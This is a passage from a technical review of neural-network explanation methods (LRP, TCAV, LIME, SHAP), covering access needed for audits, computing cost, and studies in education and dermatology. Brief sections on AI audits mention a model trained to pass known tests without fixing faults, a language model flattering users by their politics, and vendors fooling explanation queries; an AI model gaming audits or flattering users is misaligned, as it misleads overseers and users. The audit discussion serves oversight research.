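A hospital or school that sends records to a vendor's server and receives only predictions can't run LRP or TCAV. It can use LIME or SHAP instead, or ask the vendor to run the first two methods or grant more access. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019) similarly distinguishes developers, who can easily apply white-box methods to their own models, from customers of a remote service and outside testers of proprietary systems, who are limited to black-box methods.

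The buyer can estimate one missing part, the gradient at the input, by querying the network with each input raised slightly in turn and recording how the score changes. The small network that predicts whether a student will pass has three inputs, so four queries are enough to find its gradient, (4, 1, −7). Multiplying this gradient by the student's record gives the same relevances as LRP's basic rule.

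Estimating gradients from queries quickly becomes impractical outside small examples. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values and would need one query for each, plus one for the original image. Rounding also distorts the estimates. If the school's interface reports probabilities to two decimal places, raising each input in turn by 0.01 changes the answer from 0.71 to 0.72 for quizzes, leaves it at 0.71 for videos and lowers it to 0.70 for missed deadlines. Converting these probabilities back to logits gives an estimated gradient of about (4.9, 0, −4.8), so the videos seem not to matter. Such queries also cannot reveal the activations of a middle layer, which TCAV requires.

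How much the buyer loses depends on the task. The security study compared explanation methods on four systems that detect malware or vulnerable code. The researchers removed the features each method ranked highest and recorded how far the system's score fell. On a measure where lower is better, LRP averaged 0.45, LIME 0.58 and SHAP 0.82, although LIME beat LRP on one of the four systems. When the researchers repeated LIME or SHAP on the same input, fewer than half of the top features stayed the same on average, whereas LRP gave identical results every time. LIME was at a disadvantage in this test because it had only 500 altered copies of each input, while some inputs had up to 520,000 features.

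If the vendor runs LRP and sends the heatmap, the buyer has to trust the vendor. The security study describes attacks in which someone with access to a network's parameters slightly alters an input to produce an arbitrary explanation without changing the prediction. Querying the model independently with LIME or SHAP does not fully protect the buyer, because the altered inputs these methods send look unlike real data. A dishonest vendor could recognise them and answer with a different, harmless model.

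### Open-weight and closed models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run all of these methods. Lee and Millan Arias could load and run versions of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 themselves when they tested which operations their program covers. But an explanation of the published model may not cover a product built on it if the product also filters inputs or outputs.

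With a closed model, the explanation methods a user can apply depend on what the interface exposes. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call partial access "grey-box". It can include the probabilities of the possible next words, or the activations of some units. Probabilities make queries more informative, but they are still outputs. Some interfaces let customers fine-tune a model without seeing its weights, as OpenAI's did with GPT-3.5. Fine-tuning access alone doesn't provide the activations or gradients that LRP and TCAV need.

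Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, which would be enough for these methods. The user sends a program to the developer's server, which runs it on the model and returns the results but never the weights. A hospital could then upload photographs that show a certain sign of disease and get back a TCAV score, without the vendor handing over the model.

The developer would have to choose carefully what the server returns. Casper and colleagues warn that weights multiplied by their input activations may allow someone to reconstruct a model. LRP divides relevance in proportion to these products. If a unit with an activation of 3 contributes 6 to the next unit's sum, the weight connecting them must be 2. Returning only the relevance of the inputs would reveal much less, although under the basic rule, dividing each input's relevance by its value can still give the gradient.

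### What auditors need

Casper and colleagues argue that outside auditors of AI systems need white-box access, along with information about training data and methods. There are too many possible inputs to test them all, so querying a model can prove that it has a fault but not that it has none. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. White-box access lets auditors use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, fine-tune it to see whether harmful abilities come back, and look for concepts in its activations. Casper and colleagues name concept vectors as one tool for finding these concepts.

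Casper and colleagues' main example is a language model that might flatter its users by adapting its answers to their politics. An auditor with black-box access can only compare answers. With white-box access, the auditor can train a classifier to tell from the activations whether a user has said they are conservative or liberal. Casper and colleagues argue that if no classifier can do this, the auditor has stronger evidence that the model won't flatter users in this way.

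The inference is reasonable in that direction but hard to apply. A linear classifier can miss information that the model encodes. It will also often succeed, because a capable model is likely to encode what a user has just said, so success would not show that the model flatters anyone.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on black-box access, which it calls the minimum for an audit. Queries give concrete evidence about the system, work with any design, and show how the system behaves in practice. The two positions are compatible, because a thorough audit can need more than the minimum. The case for queries is strongest when auditors want to know what a system does, such as whether it rejects more applicants from one group, but white-box access matters more when they want to know why it does so.

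In January 2024, Casper and colleagues found no widely adopted norms for AI audits. As far as the public knew, developers who had let outsiders examine their leading systems had given them black-box access and limited documentation. Many proposals for audits did not specify the level of access. Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose what access they had, since an audit that finds no problems is weaker evidence if the auditors could only send queries. To reduce the risk of leaks, they suggest that auditors work on the developer's premises, as nuclear inspectors do, under confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors.

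### Explaining a substitute

Someone without access to a model's internals can train a substitute on its predictions and run LRP on that. In the security study, researchers tried this with two malware detectors, both networks with two layers of 200 units, using substitutes with one, two and three layers. For one detector, the substitutes shared about 70% of the ten most relevant features with the original, and for the other about 55%. The first detector's substitutes shared about 85% with each other, so agreement between substitutes is weak evidence that they match the original.

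The study describes this as a good alternative to black-box methods, whose results differed more from LRP's on the original. But the explanation still describes the substitute rather than the original. Suppose every student's quiz average in a school's records equals her homework average. One network could rely only on quizzes and another only on homework, and their predictions for these students could still be identical, but LRP would correctly give all the relevance to quizzes in the first network and to homework in the second.

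A substitute model can have a different explanation from the original even if their outputs match on every possible input. Suppose the inputs x₁ and x₂ are never negative. A network with hidden units x₁ + x₂ and x₁ that outputs their difference always gives the same result as a network that outputs its only hidden unit, x₂. The gamma rule can assign some of the relevance to x₁ in the first network but assigns it none in the second. Only the first network's hidden layer allows x₁ to be decoded, so a CAV for x₁ would not make sense in the second.

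Casper and colleagues report that inputs designed to make an open model fail often work on closed ones such as GPT-4 too, so different models have some things in common. Anyone can check a transferred attack by trying it on the closed model, but a transferred explanation is harder to check. The user can remove the features that mattered to the substitute model and see whether the closed model's score falls. This tests whether those features matter to the closed model, but not how it combines them.

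LIME also fits a second model to the first model's outputs, but its second model is simpler and valid only near one input. Running LRP on a substitute model is therefore post-hoc explanation in Swamy and colleagues' narrow sense, even though they call LRP itself in-hoc.

### Computing cost

Methods that read a model's internals are usually much faster than methods that query it. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* measured explanations per second on a graphics processor:

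| Network | LRP | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 204.1 | 5.8 | 2.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 188.7 | 8.7 | 4.0 |

Occlusion reruns the network for each patch it covers, and Integrated Gradients needed 25 evaluations per image. LRP took about three times as long as a prediction. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) gives a looser limit of ten times the original computation.

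Speed depends partly on the software. Achtibat and colleagues say AttnLRP needs about as much computation as a single backward pass. But when Lee and Millan Arias timed it on an image transformer, it produced 6 explanations per second, while gradient times input, which also needs just one backward pass, produced 60. Their own program produced almost 10, but on VGG16 it was slower than Zennit, at 22 explanations per second against 29.

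The security study measured the seconds per explanation on an ordinary processor, without a graphics card:

| System | LRP | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | 0.0084 | 0.031 | 9.1 |
| Mimicus+ | 0.0000017 | 0.028 | 0.43 |
| DAMD | 0.013 | 0.74 | 4.5 |
| VulDeePecker | 0.029 | 0.030 | 5.0 |

LRP's time for Mimicus+ is so short because the whole dataset fitted into one batch. The times for LIME and SHAP don't include the time spent making the altered copies and running them through the model, so the real gap between them and LRP is larger.

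Many measured times for post-hoc explanations are far shorter than the tens of minutes that Swamy and colleagues say are common. In *Shaping Up SHAP* (2023), a common version of SHAP took between 0.06 and 0.64 seconds on small models of tabular data. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) reports about 0.1 seconds for LIME and 30 to 90 seconds for SHAP, depending on the model. Slowness is therefore a good argument against SHAP on some models but a weak one against LIME on small tables.

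TCAV needs gradients for many images because its result covers a whole class. The gradient for an image doesn't depend on the CAV, so the user can calculate it once and reuse it. Testing 500 CAVs on 1,000 images requires 1,000 backward passes and 500,000 dot products, though the dot products take little compute. TCAV also requires one forward pass for each concept example and random image to record their activations.

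A buyer who pays for each query may care more about the number of queries than about time. For a course of 300 students, LIME would need 150,000 queries at 500 altered copies per student, the setting in the security study. SHAP would need 600,000 at 2,000 per student, the setting in *Shaping Up SHAP*. The vendor could run LRP for the same course with 300 forward and backward passes.

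## Uses in education

Lu and colleagues used LRP to explain a network's predictions of whether a student will answer the next question correctly. In *RIPPLE*, Asadi, Swamy and colleagues (2022) used TCAV to explain a network's predictions of whether a student will pass an online course. The viewpoint by Swamy, Frej and Käser mentions LRP and the prediction of student success in the same sentence, but the success study it cites is RIPPLE, which did not use LRP. All three also co-authored RIPPLE.

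### Knowledge tracing

Knowledge tracing estimates what a student knows from her past answers. Each question is labelled with the skill it practises, such as subtracting numbers, and the model predicts how likely she is to answer the next question correctly. Tutoring software can use the prediction to choose her exercises. The best-known traditional method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, estimates the probability that she has mastered each skill and updates it after every answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Question-centric Multi-experts Contrastive Learning Framework for Improving the Accuracy and Interpretability*, note that traditional models rely on simplifying assumptions, such as that students never forget what they have learned.

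Lu and colleagues instead trained an LSTM with 256 units, which reads a student's questions and answers in order and outputs a probability for every skill. Their paper calls these skills "concepts", but they are unrelated to concept activation vectors. The data came from the online tutoring system ASSISTments and covered 2009–2010. After removing duplicates and questions without a skill label, they had 325,637 answers by 4,151 students to 26,688 mathematics questions on 110 skills.

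The network, trained on 80% of the data, predicted 75% of the remaining answers correctly. Its AUC was 0.70. This means that, given a random correct answer and a random wrong one, the network assigned the correct answer a higher probability of being correct 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Lu and colleagues explained predictions using the epsilon rule for weighted sums and the LSTM rule that gives gates no relevance. In their example, a student had answered seven questions, and the network gave her a 0.746 probability of correctly answering the next one, which was on subtraction.

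| Question | Skill | Answer | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adding numbers | Correct | 0.15 |
| 2 | Adding numbers | Correct | 0.17 |
| 3 | Area of a rectangle | Incorrect | −0.05 |
| 4 | Area of a rectangle | Correct | 0.09 |
| 5 | Subtracting numbers | Incorrect | −0.20 |
| 6 | Subtracting numbers | Correct | 0.50 |
| 7 | Subtracting numbers | Correct | 0.58 |

The pattern makes sense. Correct answers have positive relevance and incorrect ones negative, and the subtraction questions have the most relevance. Those questions are also the most recent, so the example doesn't fully separate the effect of the skill from the effect of recency. But recency can't be the whole explanation, because the addition questions have more relevance than the later questions on area.

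### Why the relevances don't add up to the prediction

The seven relevances add up to 1.24, well above the predicted probability of 0.746. They don't match the logit either, which is 1.08.

The treatment of biases can explain the difference. Lu and colleagues' rule includes the bias in the denominator but doesn't give its share of the relevance to any input, so a negative bias increases the total when the unit's sum is positive. If LRP started from 0.746 and only the output unit had a bias, a bias of −0.71 would be enough. The inputs would have contributed 1.79 to a logit of 1.08 and would receive 1.79/1.08 × 0.746 = 1.24. In the real network, the biases inside the LSTM also raise or lower the total at every step.

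Lu and colleagues say they chose this setting to conserve more relevance for the lower layers. Only the formula's other setting, which divides the shares of the bias and the stabiliser equally among the inputs, keeps the total exact. With the setting they chose, a teacher can't read the relevance of 0.58 for the seventh question as 58 percentage points of the prediction. Dividing all the relevances by the same number wouldn't fix this, because the biases affect some questions more than others.

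Another problem is that, according to the formulas, LRP starts from the predicted probability, which is never negative, but divides it in proportion to the terms of the logit, which can be negative. This would reverse the signs whenever the network expects an incorrect answer. For example, if an earlier incorrect answer contributes −1.5 to the logit and a correct one contributes 0.5, with no bias, the logit is −1 and the probability is 0.27. The incorrect answer would then receive −1.5/−1 × 0.27 = 0.40, and the correct one −0.13. Starting from the logit gives −1.5 and 0.5, which have the expected signs.

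Lu and colleagues report sensible signs for both kinds of prediction, so their program probably started from the logit or another score that can be negative. If so, an output bias of only −0.16 would explain the total of 1.24.

### Signs and deleted questions

Lu and colleagues checked the relevances on 48,673 sequences of 15 questions. The network used the first 14 to predict the answer to the last, and it was right for 34,311 sequences. (The sequences must overlap, since 48,673 separate ones would contain 730,095 answers, more than twice as many as the dataset.)

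For each correct prediction, they counted how many of the 14 earlier questions had the expected sign, which is positive for a correct answer and negative for an incorrect one. In most sequences, at least 90% of the signs (13 of the 14 or more) were as expected. This held both for the 25,005 sequences in which the network predicted a correct answer and for the 9,306 in which it predicted an incorrect one.

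The check leaves out the 14,362 sequences that the network got wrong, about 30% of the total. A teacher would have the most reason to look at the explanation in these cases, because it might reveal the mistake.

Even for correct predictions, the check measures whether the relevances look reasonable, not whether they match what the network computed. A program that gave every correct answer a relevance of 1 and every incorrect answer a relevance of −1 would get a perfect score without using the network. If the network had learned something unexpected, such as treating several quick correct answers as a sign of guessing, a faithful explanation would score lower than that program.

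The deletion test is more informative because it runs the network again. When the network had correctly predicted that a student would answer correctly, Lu and colleagues deleted the questions with the highest relevance first. When it had correctly predicted an incorrect answer, they deleted those with the lowest relevance first. In both cases, accuracy fell faster than when they deleted questions at random. A shorter list of questions is also a fairly normal input for a knowledge-tracing network, whereas an image with patches replaced by noise is an unusual input for an image classifier.

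Random deletion is an easy comparison to beat, however. Deleting correct answers first when the network predicts a correct answer, and incorrect ones first when it doesn't, would probably also change predictions much faster than random deletion. LRP would have to beat this simple method too to show that the sizes of the relevances are informative, and not only their signs.

Lu and colleagues repeated the test on sequences for which the network's prediction had been wrong, and accuracy rose as they deleted questions. The network has only two possible predictions here, so any deletion that reverses a wrong one makes it right. The result is further evidence that the deleted questions influenced the network, but it doesn't show that LRP had identified questions that were misleading about the student.

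### The map of related skills

Lu and colleagues also used the relevances to study how the network relates skills. For every correct prediction, they paired the skill of each earlier question with the skill of the last question, leaving out pairs of identical skills. They averaged the absolute relevance for each pair, then drew an arrow to each skill from the one with the highest average.

The resulting map has large clusters that correspond roughly to algebra, geometry and statistics. The network never received a list of related skills, so it could have learned these relationships only from students' answers.

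A teacher who followed the arrows would teach some skills in the wrong order. For example, more advanced skills such as square roots and dividing fractions point to ordering real numbers, which points to ordering integers. Lu and colleagues describe ordering integers as a prerequisite, so the last arrow runs from the harder skill to the easier one. That makes sense as a prediction, since a student who can order real numbers can probably order integers too.

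Using absolute values also removes the sign, so the map doesn't show whether success in one skill raises or lowers the network's prediction for another. Lu and colleagues suggest further studies of what the map means for education.

### Larger datasets and longer histories

In a follow-up, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Does Large Dataset Matter?*, repeated the checks on EdNet, a much larger dataset:

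| | ASSISTments 2009 | EdNet |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 3,091 | 442,030 |
| Answers | 320,582 | 93,359,825 |
| Skills | 110 | 188 |
| Accuracy of the network | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| AUC of the network | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Sequences with at least 90% of signs as expected | Nearly 80% | About 50% |

On both datasets, deleting questions by relevance changed predictions faster than deleting them at random, but the difference was smaller on EdNet. Lu and colleagues conclude that LRP works on a large dataset, but less effectively, perhaps because it has more students.

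Their counts suggest another explanation. The network predicted that the student would answer correctly in 93% of the 1,187,377 EdNet test sequences. It was right 67.4% of the time, but a program that always predicted a correct answer would have been right 66.1% of the time. The network had therefore learned little that could change its prediction from one student to the next. If a prediction depends mostly on the network's biases, deleting questions will rarely reverse it, even if the explanation is accurate. Most EdNet questions also involve several skills, so the network averages several probabilities to make each prediction. One could isolate the effect of the number of students by training networks on random samples of different sizes drawn from the EdNet students.

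Lu and colleagues also compared EdNet sequences of 15, 50, 100 and 200 questions. With 15 or 50 questions, the most common result was that 90% to 100% of signs were as expected. With 100 or 200, it was 80% to 90%. Deleting questions also had a slower effect on long sequences. They take this to suggest that LRP is worse at finding the important questions in a long history.

Part of the slower effect would occur even with a perfect explanation, because deleting one question removes about 7% of a history of 14 questions but only 0.5% of a history of 199. A fairer comparison would delete the same percentage of each history. The change in the signs doesn't have this problem, though it may come mostly from old questions with relevances close to zero, whose signs hardly matter.

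A later journal article, *Interpreting Deep Learning Models for Knowledge Tracing* (Lu, Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), again evaluates the method on pairs of skills and answers. It extends the earlier map of skills, reporting that the relevances also capture differences, distances and relationships between skills.

### From LRP to simpler methods

In *An Efficient and Generic Method for Interpreting Deep Learning based Knowledge Tracing* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2023), some of the same researchers later objected that LRP applies only to specific knowledge-tracing models. Newer models use attention, external memory, graphs or convolution, so the researchers replaced LRP with gradient times input, which needs no special rules.

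Wang and colleagues tested gradient times input on five architectures and two ASSISTments datasets. For the recurrent network, deleting the five most important of 14 answers reduced accuracy from 100% to about 57%, whereas deleting five at random reduced it only to about 95%. For the other four networks, accuracy fell to between 65% and 71%. They did not compare the method with LRP, so the results don't show which is more faithful. The two can differ in an LSTM, because gradient times input also assigns relevance to the gates. Wang and colleagues call the method model-agnostic, but it requires access to the network's gradients.

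The explanations showed that, in all five networks, recent questions on the same skill matter most and old questions on other skills matter least. In the attention-based network, their average relevance was about 0.036 and 0.005, respectively. How recent a question was mattered much more for questions on the same skill than for others.

Wang and colleagues then tested this rule by removing all the old questions on other skills, about 27% of the records in one dataset and 37% in the other. The networks stayed about as accurate. For example, the memory-based network's accuracy was 0.734 both with all 1,464,555 records and with the remaining 932,799. This is better evidence than the sign check because it tests a prediction about the network that was based on the explanations.

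*A Survey of Explainable Knowledge Tracing* (2024) describes three LRP studies, all by Lu, Wang and their co-authors. It criticises LRP for scaling badly and for relying on correlations, which it says makes the explanations' fidelity doubtful. The evidence for the first criticism is the EdNet study. The second criticism confuses fidelity with causation. A faithful explanation should show any misleading correlation the network has learned, but it doesn't show that practising a skill causes a student to improve.

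Other researchers build the explanation into the model. Zhang and colleagues end their network with a layer based on item response theory, a standard method for analysing tests. In the theory's simplest form, the probability of a correct answer depends on the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. If a student's ability is 1.5 and the difficulty is 0.5, the logistic function converts the difference of 1 into a probability of 0.73.

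A teacher can understand these two numbers more easily than a list of relevances, but they don't show which past answers led the network to estimate an ability of 1.5. LRP could show this, so it can still be useful when the last layer is interpretable.

### Predicting who will pass an online course

In RIPPLE, Asadi and colleagues wanted to make a longer-term prediction of who would pass an online course, when only 40% or 60% of it was complete and teachers could still help. They used records from 23 runs of nine courses that a European university offered between 2013 and 2015.

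Many people who register for an online course leave almost at once, so Asadi and colleagues first removed students whose failure a simple model could predict with 99% accuracy from two weeks of assignments. This left 73,042 of 134,699 students, although the numbers in their table of courses add up to only 60,761.

Most earlier models used measures designed by experts, such as the number of times a student logs in. RIPPLE uses the raw record of a student's clicks, such as those that play or pause a video or submit a quiz. These clicks come at irregular intervals, since a student may do nothing for a week and then click hundreds of times in an evening.

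Raindrop, the network, is a graph neural network. Each node represents a variable in the record, such as a type of action, and each link represents how strongly two variables depend on each other. When the student takes an action, the network also updates its representation of related actions that she did not take. It then uses attention to combine each action's history, joins the results into one vector for the student and predicts whether she will fail.

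Asadi and colleagues compared it with two networks that also used raw clicks, SeFT and a transformer, and with an LSTM that used 42 measures designed by experts. The table gives the balanced accuracy for some of the courses at the 40% point, where guessing would score 0.50:

| Course | Raindrop | SeFT | Transformer | LSTM with expert measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African cities | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
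| Digital signal processing | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Launching new ventures | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Microcontrollers | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Household water treatment | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| C++ programming | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Geomatics | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.47 |

Across the 23 runs, Raindrop matched or beat SeFT in 21 and the transformer in 21. It beat the LSTM in 12 and was less than 5% worse in another six. These are good results for a model that needs no expert measures, but they are not evidence for or against TCAV, which had no part in the predictions. The results also vary widely by course. In geomatics the network was no better than guessing, so a teacher couldn't learn much about students from an explanation of its predictions there.

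### Learning habits as concepts

To explain Raindrop's predictions with TCAV, Asadi and colleagues took their concepts from earlier research on how students organise their learning:

| Dimension | Example of a measure | Groups of students |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Total time online | Higher, lower |
| Consistency | Relative time online | Uniform, more in the first half, more in the second half |
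| Regularity | Activity that repeats on the same weekdays | Higher, lower |
| Proactivity | Delay in watching lectures | Early, late |
| Control | How often the student pauses videos | Higher, lower |
| Assessment | Competency strength | Higher, lower |

For each group, they selected the 5% of students who best fitted the pattern on each measure and kept only those selected on every measure. If fewer than 100 remained, they raised the percentage until at least 100 did. They report that TCAV gave inconsistent results with fewer than 100 examples, but Kim and colleagues got a plausible result with 30 pictures per concept.

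The minimum of 100 students can make the concepts less distinct. Effort has two measures and regularity has three. If the measures were independent, reaching 100 students in a course of 3,000 would mean including the top 18% on both measures of effort, or the top 32% on all three measures of regularity, so a "highly regular" student might be only in the top third on each measure. Measures of the same habit are probably related, which should lower these percentages. The percentages are higher in small courses such as geomatics, where 100 students are more than a fifth of the 452 in the course.

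Raindrop can make predictions without the expert measures, but the groups require some of them. A teacher who wanted these explanations would still have to calculate measures such as time online for every student.

### Averaging over layers

Asadi and colleagues calculate the TCAV score in each layer of the network and take the average:

score = (1/L) · Σₗ (number of students in the class with Sₗ(s) > 0) / (number of students in the class)

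Here L is the number of layers and Sₗ(s) is student s's concept sensitivity in layer l. Averaging can hide differences between layers. If a concept scores 1 in one layer and 0 in another, the average of 0.5 looks like no effect, although every student's sensitivity is positive in the layer where it scores 1. Nicolson and colleagues found that scores do differ between layers in image networks, so separate scores would have been useful here.

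Asadi and colleagues also apply the method to individual students. With only one student, each layer's score is either 0 or 1. If the network has four layers, a single run can produce only five different averages, and an average of 0.75 means the sensitivity was positive in three of the four. A teacher might easily take 0.75 to mean that the concept had a strong effect on this student's prediction.

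### Findings for the signal-processing course

The paper presents explanations for one course, digital signal processing, at the 40% point. The network was sensitive to high effort when it predicted a pass. Consistency in the second half of the course mattered more for a pass than consistency in the first half or throughout.

The second finding is hard to interpret because "second half" is ambiguous. The course lasted ten weeks, so at the 40% point the network had data only from the first four. "Second half" may mean the last two of those weeks. If it means the second half of the whole course, the network had no data on the behaviour in question, and the CAV must represent something in students' early clicks that tends to go with it. The advice to a student would differ in each case.

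They also compared a high performer with a low performer. Consistency in the second half was important for the high performer, and consistency in the first half for the low performer. The high performer had low regularity. The low performer's low assessment score pointed to failure.

Asadi and colleagues also compared the network's correct and wrong predictions to find out why it made mistakes. The network was more sensitive to low regularity when it correctly predicted a pass, and to high regularity when it wrongly predicted one. It was sensitive to high effort in both cases. They suggest that regular habits misled the network about some students, and that it probably predicts a pass for anyone who puts in a lot of effort. They propose checking this by looking at how regular and hard-working the students in each group actually were. A more direct test would be to change only the regularity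 or effort in a student's record and run the network again.

### Whether the score shows a direction

The strangest result is that the network was sensitive to high assessment scores when it predicted failure. Asadi and colleagues say that the TCAV score gives "no indication on its direction", and suggest that doing well in assessments is really a sign of not failing. They support this with the distribution of assessment scores among students predicted to fail.

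Their formula doesn't fit this remark, because it counts only positive sensitivities and so does show a direction. A score of 0.9 for high assessment and failure would mean that, on average across layers, moving the activations towards those of students with high assessment scores makes failure more likely for 90% of the class. If high assessment made failure less likely, the score should be close to 0.

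The distribution of assessment scores doesn't explain this, because it describes the students and not how the network responds to a change in its activations. The puzzle is harder to explain because low assessment pointed to failure for the low performer, as one would expect.

Several explanations are possible. The program may have reversed a sign, an easy mistake because the data code failure as 1 and passing as 0. The average may also combine layers that disagree. Finally, the CAV may represent something other than good results. The inputs that Asadi and colleagues list include the number of attempts at each problem but not the marks, so the network would have to infer assessment results from behaviour. If good students need fewer attempts, the CAV for high assessment may partly mean "few submissions", which could also be typical of students who are about to give up.

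The scores for each layer, and for low assessment in the same class, would help to distinguish these possibilities. Until someone checks these scores, a teacher shouldn't conclude anything from the assessment result. The other findings are also in doubt, because a reversed sign would affect them.

RIPPLE compares the concepts with groups of 100 random students, but doesn't delete clicks or add a known cue to test whether the explanations are faithful. Its evidence for TCAV is therefore weaker than Lu and colleagues' evidence for LRP, although its predictions are more useful to someone running a course.

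### Evidence from teachers and students

No teachers or students used the explanations in these studies. Lu and colleagues tested the relevance scores only by computer. Asadi and colleagues chose their two example students partly to show how an educator could decide when to intervene, but no educator took part. Wang and colleagues suggest that explanations could increase students' trust and help them adjust their learning, but leave the effect on education to future research.

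Most studies with human participants concern other methods. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* describes three such studies in addition to the interviews with 26 university educators. In one, 56 teachers evaluated explanations from models that are interpretable by design. In another, 20 experts in the science of learning discussed conflicting explanations. In the third, 114 university students judged whether they could act on feedback that a language model had written from explanations. The thesis's summary of this work mentions LIME and SHAP but not LRP or TCAV, even though its author had worked on RIPPLE. Later uses of LRP or TCAV with real classes seem to be rare or absent, and more recent work has moved towards interpretable models.

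Williamson and Kizilcec (2021), in *Effects of Algorithmic Transparency in Bayesian Knowledge Tracing on Trust*, ran a survey experiment with 170 people to measure how verbal and visual explanations of Bayesian knowledge tracing affect attitudes towards it. The same design would work for LRP, but it measures only attitudes, and people can trust a wrong explanation. A stronger test would give some teachers only the predictions and others the predictions with relevances, include cases where the network is wrong, and compare how often each group notices the mistake and chooses a suitable exercise.

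## Uses in dermatology

Dermatology suits tests of concept activation vectors better than education does, because doctors already agree on names for what they look for, and some public image collections include these names as labels. Swamy and colleagues credit in-hoc methods with successfully identifying skin conditions. As with RIPPLE, though, a network made the predictions rather than the explanation method. Researchers then used TCAV to study what the network had learned.

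### What doctors look for

Melanoma is an aggressive skin cancer that can look much like a naevus, or mole. To tell them apart, dermatologists use dermoscopy, which means examining the skin through a lit magnifier that makes patterns of pigment visible. Lucieri, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, describe the main features, mostly in the terms of an international consensus conference:

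| Feature | Appearance | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Pigment network | A grid of pigmented lines, even if typical and uneven if atypical | Typical: naevus. Atypical: possibly melanoma |
| Streaks | Lines that extend outwards from the lesion | Regular: harmless. Irregular: melanoma |
| Dots and globules | Small spots and larger rounded structures | Regular: naevus. Irregular: melanoma |
| Regression structures | Fine grey-blue dots, or areas whiter than the skin around them | Melanoma |
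| Blue-whitish veil | A blue area without structure, under a whitish haze | Melanoma |
| Asymmetry | Uneven outline, structures or colours | Melanoma |
| Three or more colours | Several colours within one lesion | Melanoma |

These definitions leave room for judgement, and doctors often disagree about whether a lesion has a particular feature.

### What a heatmap of the lesion leaves out

If a heatmap covers the lesion, the model's answer probably depended on the lesion and not on the skin around it. The heatmap doesn't show which feature of the lesion mattered. A typical and an atypical pigment network can occupy the same pixels, and a veil can lie over either. Asymmetry has no location, because it is a relation between parts of the lesion. Lucieri and colleagues contrast skin lesions with photographs of cars, where tyres and headlights are in separate places.

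Giavina-Bianchi, Vitor and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques*, compared heatmaps with doctors' criteria. They applied Grad-CAM, three related methods and LIME to 100 melanomas that a network had classified correctly. Two dermatologists, who also co-wrote the paper, graded each lesion for asymmetry, irregular borders and number of colours, then graded the heatmaps for the same properties. The heatmap grades agreed fully or partly with the lesion grades in 93.6% of cases for Grad-CAM and 84.6% for Score-CAM, the lowest of the five methods.

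This agreement is weak evidence that the network used the three criteria. To grade asymmetry, the dermatologists divided the heatmap itself into quarters and judged whether the quarters differed. An asymmetric heatmap on an asymmetric lesion therefore counted as agreement, even if the network had responded only to a dark spot on one side. All 100 images also showed melanomas, which usually have these features. The researchers had removed most of the background from the images before the network classified them.

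A 2026 study, *Morphology-guided attention networks for explainable skin cancer detection under clinical uncertainty*, has a similar weakness. It treats maps that highlight the lesion rather than the background as support for the model's interpretability, but the network uses an outline of the lesion to guide its attention, so the maps should highlight the lesion by design. In *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a review of 125 studies, Sonune, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) warn that heatmaps can look convincing even when a network relies on an irrelevant cue.

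### TCAV on a skin-cancer classifier

Lucieri and colleagues wanted to know whether a network had learned the features in dermatologists' vocabulary. They examined an Inception v4 network from RECOD, a laboratory at the University of Campinas in Brazil. The network was trained on 9,640 images and was one of seven that RECOD combined to enter a 2017 competition to classify lesions as melanoma, naevus or seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. The combined system had the best AUC in the competition for melanoma, 0.874, but the results don't explain that system's answers because the study covered only one of its networks.

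The concept examples came from two public collections. PH2 has 200 dermoscopic images, 40 of melanomas and the rest of naevi. Derm7pt has 1,011 cases, and the researchers used the 823 that were melanomas or naevi. Some features had few examples. PH2 has only 25 images with regression structures and 36 with a blue-whitish veil, while derm7pt has 233 and 182 respectively.

Lucieri and colleagues took concept examples and counterexamples from the same collection, whereas Kim and colleagues often used random images as counterexamples. A CAV for "veil" is therefore trained to separate lesions with a veil from lesions without one, so it can't simply separate skin from other subjects. Lucieri and colleagues trained 20 CAVs per concept on the activations of one layer, mixed_6h, each time with a different balanced sample. For comparison, they trained 50 random CAVs, each on 1,000 randomly labelled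 images from another collection, and used a t-test to check whether the TCAV scores of the concept and random CAVs differed.

#### Recognising the concepts

On derm7pt, the classifiers recognised every concept in new images significantly better than the random baseline. Lucieri and colleagues concede that the accuracies were not very high. The paper shows the exact values only in bar charts.

On PH2, many classifiers scored close to the baseline, which Lucieri and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples. They left out concepts with an accuracy below 55%, a lenient threshold, since guessing gives 50% on balanced sets. Nicolson and colleagues focused their main experiments on CAVs with an accuracy of at least 90%.

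#### Scores by diagnosis

The paper also plots the TCAV scores, and its text gives only their direction, with 0.5 as the neutral value. For naevi and melanomas, nearly all the directions matched medical teaching:

| Concepts | Collection | Naevus | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical network, regular streaks, regular dots and globules | Derm7pt | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 |
| Atypical network, irregular streaks, irregular dots and globules, regression structures, veil | Derm7pt | Below 0.5 | Above 0.5 |
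| Typical network, regular dots and globules, symmetry | PH2 | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 |
| Asymmetry along two axes, three or more colours | PH2 | Below 0.5 | Above 0.5 |

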